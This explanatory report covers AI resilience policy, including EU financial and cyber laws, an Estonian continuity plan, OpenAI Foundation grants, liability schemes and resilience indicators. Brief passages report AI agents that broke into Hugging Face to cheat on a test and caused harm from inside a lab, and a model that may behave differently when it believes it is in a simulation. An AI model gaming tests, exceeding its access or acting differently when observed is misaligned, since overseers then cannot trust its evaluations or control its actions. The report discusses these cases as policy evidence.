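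The law also covers companies that sell computing services to banks. A bank has to keep a register of its contracts with them, and each contract for a critical function has to include service levels, help during incidents, rights of inspection and a way to leave. European supervisors directly oversee the suppliers the financial system depends on most. Their first list, published in November 2025, has 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Buying an AI model through Microsoft's cloud therefore gives a bank a supplier under direct European oversight, which it may not have if it buys the same model from the developer.

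The supervisors have fairly weak power over those suppliers. If a supplier refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, the supervisors can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. That comes to about 0.5% of a year's turnover, compared with the AI Act's 3%. The supervisors can only recommend changes to how the supplier works. But if the supplier ignores a serious risk, national authorities can make banks suspend or end their contracts with it, which is probably a stronger threat.

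### A resilience law that is mostly prevention

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of products with digital parts, from baby monitors to the software on a bank's servers. They have to assess a product's security risks before selling it, ship it without known exploitable flaws, make its default settings secure and limit the ways attackers can get in. After the sale they have to provide security updates, usually for at least five years. Most of these duties start on December 11, 2027. Since September 11, 2026, makers have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product.

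Nearly all of this is prevention, because it lowers the chance that an attack on the product succeeds. In *The ministry's perspective* (2026), published by Estonia's cybersecurity authority RIA, the ministry preparing to apply the Act there describes its aim as getting safer digital products to the market. The Act also has some resilience requirements. For example, a product should keep its essential functions available after an incident and limit the harm a breach does to other devices. But manufacturers do not have to help their customers carry on without the product.

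The Cyber Resilience Act also does not normally cover a service that a customer only uses online. If a bank installs fraud-detection software on its own servers, the software's maker has duties under the Act. If the bank instead sends its payment data to an AI model in the supplier's data centre, it has to rely on DORA and its contract.

### An AI supplier fails on a Tuesday

Suppose a bank uses a general-purpose model from an outside supplier to check every payment for fraud before releasing it. The supplier's service fails at 9:00 on a Tuesday and returns at 17:00. The table shows who has to act under each law, assuming the model has systemic risk and its developer has signed the code.

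| Stage | AI Act and its code | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The supplier tests the model for severe risks, reduces them, secures the model and reports to the AI Office | The bank registers the contract, secures the right to leave it, and tests a way to check payments without the model |
| During | The supplier reports the outage only if it is a serious incident | The bank switches to its fallback and notifies its supervisor and any customers whose money is affected |
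| After | The supplier explains any serious incident, and the AI Office may order changes | The bank finds the cause, revises its plan and files a final report |

The supplier could comply fully with the AI Act and still have this outage, because the systemic-risk duties concern what a model might do rather than whether it is available. The high-risk rules cover AI that decides who gets a loan but exclude AI that detects financial fraud, so they would not help either.

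The bank therefore does most of the reporting. By 11:00 the outage has lasted two hours and the delays have affected more than a tenth of the service's customers. Each of these meets a threshold for a major incident. If the bank classifies the incident as major at noon, its first notice is due by 16:00 that day and the fuller report by 16:00 on Friday.

The harm to customers depends on the fallback. Suppose 100,000 payments arrive every hour, and the bank's older fraud checks and staff can process 70,000. Over an eight-hour outage, 240,000 payments build up. If the AI model can check 120,000 an hour when it returns, the bank needs another 12 hours to catch up. If staff keep the older checks running alongside the model, the bank can clear the backlog in under three hours. A rehearsal that ended as soon as the model came back would not test this recovery period.

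The AI Office might never receive a report. An eight-hour outage may be serious, but it is hardly irreversible, so the two-day deadline probably does not apply. If a thief had broken into the supplier and copied the model's weights, the supplier would have five days to report the breach, even if the bank noticed nothing. Regulators can therefore learn from DORA reports how much an outage harmed customers, and may learn from AI Act reports that a criminal has a dangerous model, but would miss one of these facts if they had only one of the laws.

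### Estonia chooses what must not fail

DORA protects one industry, but a country also has to decide which services matter most when several fail at once. In 2007, cyberattacks linked to Russia disrupted Estonia's government, banking and media networks, according to the Australian defence journal The Forge. In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026) draw on that experience to plan for attacks that AI makes cheaper and more frequent. The group includes officials, bankers, a university professor and staff of Nortal, a technology company that works for governments. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs presents the plan on its website as a contribution to debate, so it is not yet state policy.

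The proposal begins with a "minimum viable state", a short list of functions that the country cannot lose even for an hour. The list includes the population register, control of the power grid and water supply, emergency phone lines, settlement between banks at the central bank, and the main payment systems. A function belongs on it only if losing that function would, within minutes or hours, directly threaten something like life, public order or the financial system, and it cannot acceptably run at reduced capacity. The law would fix the list and limit its length, because protecting every function to the same standard would leave none of them well protected.

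Most large banks are in the next tier, where services can run at reduced capacity for hours or days. The outage in the example would therefore be tolerable as long as the systems that move money between banks kept working. If the same AI model also checked every payment on those systems, it would become part of the minimum viable state and need a much better fallback.

For each function on the list, officials would keep a register of what it depends on, who supplies each dependency and what would replace it if the supply failed. The state could run the function itself, regulate a domestic supplier, share a supplier with allies, or buy the service with the right to inspect it and end the contract. Raieste and colleagues worry that a foreign supplier could withdraw a service, slow it down or raise its price when the country needs it most. A US government order has already suspended access to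 one AI system, Mythos 5.

They describe a fallback that nobody has used as only "a hope", and they want the state to rehearse every fallback on a public schedule.

The plan's "trust backbone" is the set of services people use to check whether something is genuine: digital identity, electronic signatures, official registers, secure data exchange, audit records and protected hosting. For example, if an official digitally signs each change to the property register, an intruder cannot secretly transfer a house to someone else. Relying on a few shared services makes them tempting targets. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* acknowledges this risk and recommends protecting them heavily, running alternatives on different technology, and keeping copies of the most important registers in other clouds or in a friendly country.

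Part of this idea was tested in 2017, when Estonia's government suspended the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards because of a flaw. The country kept functioning because people had other ways to prove who they were. This is good evidence for having alternatives, but the conditions were fairly mild, since researchers had told the government about the flaw some two months earlier and no attacker had forced the suspension.

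### Attacks that do not decide anything

Raieste and colleagues expect some attacks to get through and want to make them "non-decisive", meaning that an attack can succeed technically without achieving its political purpose. They think a hostile state usually attacks a democracy's computers to make its government look incompetent and its citizens lose trust. If payments still clear, ambulances still arrive and officials quickly explain what went wrong, the attacker gains little for the money it spent.

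Suppose that during the bank's outage someone releases a forged video of the finance minister announcing that savings are gone. Customers who believed it might all try to withdraw their money, and the video could do far more damage than the outage. The plan would require public bodies and essential operators to disclose serious incidents within 24 hours, and would give each ministry one official channel where people could check its statements. But 24 hours may be too slow, since people can move their savings by phone in minutes. Raieste and colleagues point to a faster response in Taiwan, where ministries publish a signed clarification within about an hour of a rumour appearing.

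In the expected-loss model, this approach lowers the loss from each attack and may also lower the number of attacks, because a planner who expects little political gain may not attack. It should work best against hostile states with political aims. It would do little to discourage a thief who wants customers' data or a terrorist who wants to kill people. It also would not have discouraged the agents that broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test.

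The plan also includes a good deal of prevention. Raieste and colleagues want compulsory security controls, independent audits and limits on how many systems an organisation connects to the internet. They would let a regulator "ground" an unsafe system, as an aviation authority grounds aircraft, by suspending it or making the operator switch to a tested fallback. The power would be temporary and a court could review it.

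### AI in American infrastructure

Power companies, transport networks and telephone companies in the United States are building AI into their core operations, but no equivalent of DORA covers them all. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that they are doing so faster than they can manage the risks. Their agenda, published on December 3, is for federal and state governments, companies and nonprofits.

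AI helps to run the power grid, but it also depends on electricity, data centres, water and communications. If AI and the grid fail together, recovery can be much harder than if only one had failed. For example, engineers may rely on a hosted AI system to restart the grid after a blackout, but the data centre that runs it may have no power until the grid restarts. The engineers therefore need a way to restart at least part of the grid without AI. A plan that lists the AI system and the electricity supply as separate risks could miss this mutual dependence.

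Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. They want companies to act before AI becomes too expensive to remove or redesign. They cite the precedent of utilities, which gradually connected their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

The Estonian plan traces what a country's essential functions depend on, while the Carnegie agenda traces what will come to depend on a given technology. A country would benefit from doing both. The Estonian method identifies the most important services, but its findings may be out of date a month later if a water company adopts a new AI system. Reviewing AI systems before companies install them would catch that change, but without a list of essential functions, reviewers could spend too long on systems that hardly matter.

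Pendleton and colleagues contrast an AI failure at a bank, which might only cause an unneeded fraud alert, with one at a utility, which could cut off electricity or water. This contrast is reasonable for a single bank, but the Estonian plan puts settlement between banks in the same tier as the grid because firms everywhere might be unable to pay for food, fuel or wages if it stopped. The harm from an AI failure depends more on the function affected and how many firms share the same system than on the industry.

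Rules written early, for today's models, may suit later ones badly. Rules can also be delayed, as when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI because the standards were late. Some measures avoid both problems because they do not depend on how the model works. For example, a water company can keep manual valves and train people to use them, whatever AI it buys.

### What release rules do badly

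The AI Act's main weakness is that it relies on tests that may miss a danger, and developers run most of those tests themselves. The investigation of Mythos 5 suggests that a model that believes it is in a simulation may behave differently after release. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, campaigners and researchers point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about how much computing power a developer has used.

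The AI Office has few people for this. According to Soares, it had 145 staff in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. In August it sent requests to more than 30 companies, so it has roughly one safety specialist per company. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, but they still need funding in the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Until then, the office would do better to study a few of the most capable models closely than to read every company's reports.

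Rules that apply only at release also come too late for some of the most serious risks. In July, OpenAI's agents caused harm from inside the laboratory, before the research model was on the market, so even good tests at release would not have prevented it. If a court rejected the Commission's view of the research exemption, the EU would have to amend the Act to cover models that a company builds and uses internally.

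Withdrawing a model works well only while its developer controls every copy. The developer of a hosted model can switch it off for European customers within minutes, but no order from the Commission can recall open weights that people have already downloaded. Nearly all the AI Act's value for open-weight models therefore comes from what developers do before publishing them.

### What continuity rules do badly

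DORA works best for services a bank has listed and failures its staff can imagine. If employees start using a chatbot without permission to prepare loan decisions, the bank's register will not include it, and nobody will have planned for its loss. Raieste and colleagues warn of the same problem in government, where an unapproved AI tool is in effect a supplier the state never chose.

Plans that work for one bank may also fail when every bank needs them at once. Suppose 40 banks use the same AI supplier and name the same second supplier as their fallback, but the second supplier has spare capacity for only five. Each bank tests the switch on a different day and passes, but in a real outage 35 would have no fallback. DORA requires banks to consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier, and supervisors can see the contracts of many banks. But to find this problem, supervisors would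 have to compare the banks' fallbacks and test several at the same time.

Outages are easy to notice, but if an AI model keeps running and starts to approve fraudulent payments, a bank might not notice for weeks, and it would not start its continuity plan until then. DORA covers corrupted data as well as lost service, but its deadlines begin only when the bank knows about the problem. A bank could reduce this risk by having staff or a different system recheck a random sample of the model's decisions every day.

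Three years is also a long time between simulated attacks, given how fast AI changes. A supplier may replace its model several times between tests, and attackers will have better models too. Attackers now exploit some flaws within a day of publication, so a bank needs smaller, more frequent tests between the large ones, especially after its supplier changes the model.

Continuity rules can make the AI Act easier to enforce, though they cannot make a dangerous model safer. If the Commission withdrew a model that thousands of European organisations used, the outage would be like Tuesday's, except that the service might never return. Officials who expected hospitals and payment systems to fail might leave a dangerous model on the market. Banks should already have a fallback under DORA, and another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, sets more general continuity planning requirements for hospitals, energy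 companies and other essential organisations. The Commission could ask both groups to rehearse the sudden withdrawal of their main AI model before it has to order one.

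## Paying for resilience and measuring it

The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to pay for their own resilience tests. No comparable rule makes anyone pay for cleaner air in schools or an early warning system for new diseases, which mostly benefit people other than the buyer. Governments fund some of this work, and now so does the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it.

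### What the OpenAI Foundation counts as resilience

OpenAI's early team believed that a good outcome depended mainly on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The OpenAI co-founder Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, now calls that only one part of the puzzle and describes a programme with four initial areas:

- Biology, where the foundation wants to keep dangerous materials and expertise from attackers, detect outbreaks early, and improve protective equipment, indoor air and treatments.
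- Cybersecurity, especially for important organisations that can't afford strong AI-based defences.
- The safety of AI models, through independent evaluators, public systems for checking models in use, and alignment research.
- The effects of AI on young people, starting with independent research on how it affects their learning, relationships and development.

Model safety is prevention by almost any definition. Wildavsky would have called it anticipation, and Bernardi and colleagues would class most of it as capability-modifying interventions. Keeping materials from an attacker is also prevention. The OpenAI Foundation describes the whole programme on its home page as "practical technical solutions for maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks", a description that could cover nearly all work on AI safety.

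The meaning of "resilience" has broadened elsewhere as well. For *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, Woollaston (2026) gathered views from more than 50 experts, who did not entirely agree on what it meant. To a backup team it meant restoring a system after an AI agent had damaged it, while to a governance team it meant proof for regulators. A broad label does not harm the work itself, but it makes budgets hard to interpret, because someone who sees a large sum for "resilience" cannot tell how much of it pays for recovery.

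Zaremba supports the programme by comparing AI to fire and electricity. Fire kept people warm but also burned down their cities, until societies added fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire brigades and building codes. Electricity caused fires and fatal shocks after Thomas Edison's power station began lighting Manhattan in 1882. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and a national electrical code eventually made it safe enough for a child to use a light switch. The critical difference, in Zaremba's view, is that societies took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to become resilient to electricity, but have only years to do the same for AI.

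The analogy supports using many layers of protection, but it gives little support for relying mainly on recovery, because insulation, fire-resistant walls and most of a building code are meant to prevent accidents. The people who made or sold the product also paid for these measures, since manufacturers had to insulate the wire and builders had to follow the code.

### The $25 billion and the grants so far

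Zaremba explains in a footnote that the foundation expects to invest $25 billion "in the years ahead" in AI resilience and the life sciences together. Woollaston counts the full $25 billion as a commitment to resilience. Euronews (2025), working from an Associated Press report, described the commitment correctly.

Neither gives a split of the $25 billion, and the grants announced so far lean towards the life sciences. In April 2026 the foundation announced $100 million for work on diseases such as Alzheimer's. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in additional funding for scientific datasets. When Zaremba wrote, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. If it divided the $25 billion in proportion to these three amounts, resilience would get about $9 billion, though nothing commits it to do so.

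Most of the money has been promised but not yet paid. The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, all in OpenAI shares or rights to shares, and gave away about $41 million that year, according to the tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It has since sped up, approving $1 billion in grants across all its programmes in the eight months to early December 2026 and paying out several hundred million. Zaremba promised to publish the resilience grants soon, but the foundation's home page does not list them.

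One grant is public because its recipient, SecureBio, described it. SecureBio looks for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. It received $17.2 million to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from 14 days to three. It will also expand its swab programme to three more cities and pay outsiders to look for ways to evade its detection system. If cases double every 3.5 days, a warning 11 days earlier means there are about one-ninth as many cases when the response begins. The three-day turnaround is a good target for a resilience grant because anyone can check in a year whether SecureBio has met it.

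The same organisation tests OpenAI's models for biological risks, so the grant creates a possible conflict of interest. SecureBio says the money can fund only its detection work, a separately led team evaluates models, and the grant places no limits on what its staff can publish. SecureBio reported that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused dangerous requests, which is some evidence that the separation works. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice if the wording of its reports gradually became kinder.

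OpenAI the company pays for similar work separately. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* announces OpenAI grants for 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience. Scientific American reports that one grant will fund an international system through which the Nuclear Threat Initiative can share warnings about biological threats from AI. The company's larger programs, Daybreak for cyber defenders and Rosalind Biodefense, rely heavily on access to its own models.

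### Who carries the burden

Critics in security studies object that resilience moves the burden from those who create a risk to those exposed to it. *Genealogies of Resilience* (Walker and Cooper, 2011) traces the idea from Holling's ecology into finance, security and development aid. It argues that the idea spread so easily because it fits the economist Friedrich Hayek's view of markets as complex systems that no government can plan. On this view, officials cannot foresee the next crisis, so people must learn to live with crises. *Resilience as Embedded Neoliberalism* (Joseph, 2013) argues that resilience policies, particularly in Britain and the United States, make individuals and communities responsible for their own security while the state steers them from a distance. *Resilient Life* (Evans and Reid, 2014) goes further and claims that people who learn to be resilient come to accept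 danger as permanent, so they adapt to the world and give up trying to change it.

None of these works is about AI, but their objection easily applies to it. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, by Catherine Simons and colleagues, acknowledges that talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and leave the people it affects to adjust. Zaremba's history is open to this criticism because it describes general-purpose technologies as things that "arrive", although OpenAI decides what to build and when to release it.

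Kapoor and Narayanan remark that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. That is an advantage for a politician who needs votes and wants to avoid a fight with a rich industry, but Joseph would see it as a clear example of the problem. Suppose an AI company earns $10 million from a new model that also makes fraud easier, and 1,000 hospitals each spend $20,000 on better mail filters and training as a result. The hospitals' combined $20 million doesn't appear in the company's accounts, so the release looks profitable even if society loses by it.

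The remark is also not quite true of Kapoor and Narayanan's own proposals. They recommend measures such as compulsory incident reports and transparency rules, and a developer would have to hire people to comply with them.

The critics are right about the incentive, but their argument does not show that hospitals should stop preparing. It is much stronger as an objection to the way governments pay for resilience than to resilience itself. Hospitals need backups against ransomware whatever OpenAI does, since criminals can download models from other developers. Only hospital staff can practise working without their computers, but someone else can pay for their time.

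The OpenAI Foundation uses wealth from an AI company to pay for other people's defences. However, the payments are voluntary, and the foundation decides which risks to fund. Its wealth also depends on OpenAI's success. A law that slowed the release of new models might reduce both the danger and the value of the foundation's shares, so the foundation has a financial reason to prefer defences that don't slow releases. OpenAI could also cite the grants when it argues against such a law.

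### Charging the developers

Economists would expect markets to underfund resilience, whoever causes the risk, because much of it is a public good that benefits even those who don't pay for it. Suppose an early warning system costs $20 million a year and saves 1,000 hospitals $100,000 each. Together the hospitals would save $100 million, but no single hospital would pay $20 million to save $100,000. Bengio and colleagues make this point about resilience to AI in general, and Mahajan and Trefethen make it about scientific data. Someone therefore has to organise the funding, which could come from taxpayers, donors or AI developers.

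A levy would be the simplest way to charge developers. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the United States began collecting five cents on every barrel of oil for a fund that pays for cleaning up spills. The government then tries to recover the cost from whoever caused the spill. A 1% levy on annual AI sales of $100 billion would raise $1 billion a year, and the money would be available before a disaster. But a flat levy charges careful and reckless developers at the same rate. It would also collect little from a company that gives its models away, even though models with open weights can be the hardest to control.

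In principle, liability distinguishes careful developers from reckless ones, because a company pays only for harm it causes. A victim has to prove the connection, which may be hard when a criminal used several models. A more basic problem is that the worst losses could exceed what a developer can pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can't pay more than $100 billion, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion and it has a financial reason to care about only a tenth of the harm.

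To close this gap, Weil (2024) suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts add punitive damages when a developer causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the larger risk, so the developer would pay for it before a catastrophe happened. The breach at Hugging Face shows that near misses happen, but a court would still have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody knows.

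Compulsory insurance would make developers pay before any harm occurs. American nuclear operators must insure each plant, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators contribute to a common pool, up to a legal limit. Each operator therefore has a reason to care about the others' safety. The few companies that build frontier models could form a similar pool, and premiums could vary with each company's safety score, like the surcharge proposed for catastrophe bonds. Insurers still lack the data to set such premiums well. A low limit on contributions would also subsidize developers, since victims or taxpayers would bear the rest of the loss.

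A levy is better suited to funding shared defences such as disease monitoring, while liability and risk-based premiums do more to change how developers behave. A government that used only a levy could fund hospitals but might not reduce the number of incidents.

### Indicators for a country

People who pay for resilience will want to know whether it has improved. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* is meant to measure a country's readiness for AI before anything goes wrong. It uses indicators, which are observable stand-ins for things that can't be observed directly. For example, a country's number of users on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can stand in for its supply of cybersecurity professionals.

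Besides coping and adaptive capacity, the framework has indicators for vulnerability, meaning background conditions that make harm more likely or worse. It counts institutional transformation as part of adaptive capacity. The table gives example indicators from the framework and from Simons and colleagues, who apply theirs to companies whose AI agents act on behalf of customers.

| Category | Examples for a country | Examples for a company |
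|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services, poor population health | How widely customers use its agents, how much the agents may do without approval |
| Coping capacity | Speed of installing patches, medical stockpiles | Ways to halt an agent, records of what it did, help for people it harmed |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future security staff, screening of DNA orders | Tests before release, public incident reports, defensive tools for others |

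Assessors can collect the data from questionnaires, experts or published statistics, and report a score or a label such as "high readiness". Gandhi and colleagues used the framework to assess Australia's readiness for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks, but gave no overall score. They found that Australia could improve, among other things, its stockpiles for health emergencies, its screening of purchases that could help make chemical or biological weapons, and its government agencies' cybersecurity. They left out loss of control because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to assess a country's readiness for it.

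The trial's main difficulty was that nobody had defined how resilient a country needs to be. Many of the sources were rankings, which showed only how Australia compared with other countries, and even the top-ranked country could be badly prepared if all the others were too. Some data were also out of date, and no cybersecurity index had enough published detail to be useful.

The framework's best source for biological risks was the Global Health Security Index. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States first in the world and Britain second, shortly before both had very high death rates from COVID-19. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), some of whom had helped to build the index, later reported in *BMJ Global Health* that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, after accounting for older populations and unreported deaths. The index may therefore be useful on average but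 badly wrong about a particular country. Its top score for the United States reflected laboratories, plans and stockpiles, which are much easier to count than a government's willingness to act early or the public's willingness to follow its advice.

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use the results to set safeguards, for instance by refusing more requests in countries with weak cyber defences. This would work poorly for attacks across borders. A criminal can use a model in a well-defended country to attack a hospital in a badly defended one, so the developer would need to know where the victims are, and it usually cannot.

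### Indicators for a company

In 2026, Simons and colleagues reversed the framework to ask how a company's decisions affect the resilience of everyone else. They chose 16 indicators (four for vulnerability, four for coping and eight for adaptive capacity) and applied them to 21 public documents from Microsoft. They picked Microsoft partly because it publishes so much about AI governance. They searched the documents for 306 keywords, read the matching passages, and kept the 142 relevant ones.

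Microsoft's documents covered the indicators best where resilience also helps sell products, such as verifying an agent's identity and providing security tools. They were weaker where a commitment could cost the company money. Simons and colleagues found gaps in its commitments to fixed red lines, emergency shutdowns, public incident reports and repairing harm to other people. Its guidance on recommended uses also shifted responsibility for safe use to customers. This supports the critics' view that companies favour the kinds of resilience that cost them least, though one company is not enough to establish a pattern.

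Risk thresholds had 25 relevant passages, more than any other indicator, and error repair had 15, yet both lacked firm commitments. A simple count of passages would have hidden this, so Simons and colleagues judged whether each passage was a commitment or only an aspiration, and did not give Microsoft a score. If a government later rewarded companies for high scores, the companies could easily raise them by publishing more documents.

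The method also cannot show whether Microsoft does what it has written, or whether it does useful things it has not disclosed. Until someone checks whether companies that cover more indicators have fewer or less serious incidents, as Simons and colleagues propose, a good profile is evidence only that a company has good documents.

### From plans to performance

Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Much of the available information concerns what people have spent or prepared, such as a billion dollars in credits for cyber defence or a stockpile of masks. This information doesn't show how many people would be safe in an emergency. The masks, for example, might have expired, or be in a warehouse that nobody can open at night.

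Rehearsals and real shocks provide much better evidence, because people can measure how far a service falls and how quickly it returns. Bruneau and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, combined the two into one number for earthquakes. If Q(t) is the percentage of normal service at time t, the loss of resilience is the area between full service and actual service until recovery is complete:

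R = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt

Suppose a cyberattack cuts a hospital to 40% of its normal service, and it recovers steadily over ten days. Plotted over time, the lost service forms a triangle with an area of 60 × 10 ÷ 2, or 300 percentage-point days. After a year of preparation, a similar attack cuts service to 60%, and the hospital recovers steadily over five days. The loss is now 40 × 5 ÷ 2, or 100 percentage-point days, so preparation appears to have cut the loss by two thirds.

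The hospital still has to choose what counts as service. If it measured only the number of patients treated, it could improve its result by treating minor injuries and sending the most serious cases elsewhere. The two attacks also have to be similar, or the result may have improved only because the second attacker was less skilled. An unannounced drill with the same scenario each year would allow a fairer comparison, though staff might learn the scenario without getting better at handling surprises.

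### Measuring events that do not happen

Prevention is harder to judge by its results. Suppose a new barrier halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster then rises from about 82% to 90%, so a government would learn almost nothing from ten such years about whether the barrier worked. To be about 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 1%, it would need roughly 300 years without a disaster under the same conditions, but AI models change every few months.

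However, people can test the barrier directly. A developer can send thousands of dangerous requests to a model in an afternoon and count the refusals, and a buyer can place decoy orders with DNA suppliers. Nobody can test a country's response to a pandemic that way. SecureBio can check whether its system detects a harmless sample within three days, but not whether ministers would act on the warning.

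Recovery has the advantage that ordinary shocks test it regularly, without anyone arranging them. Influenza returns most winters and software fails every month, so a hospital can measure how well it copes several times a year. But these measurements are least informative about the events that matter most. Quick recovery from four ordinary outages is weak evidence of how a hospital would cope with an attack that disabled its suppliers and neighbours at the same time.
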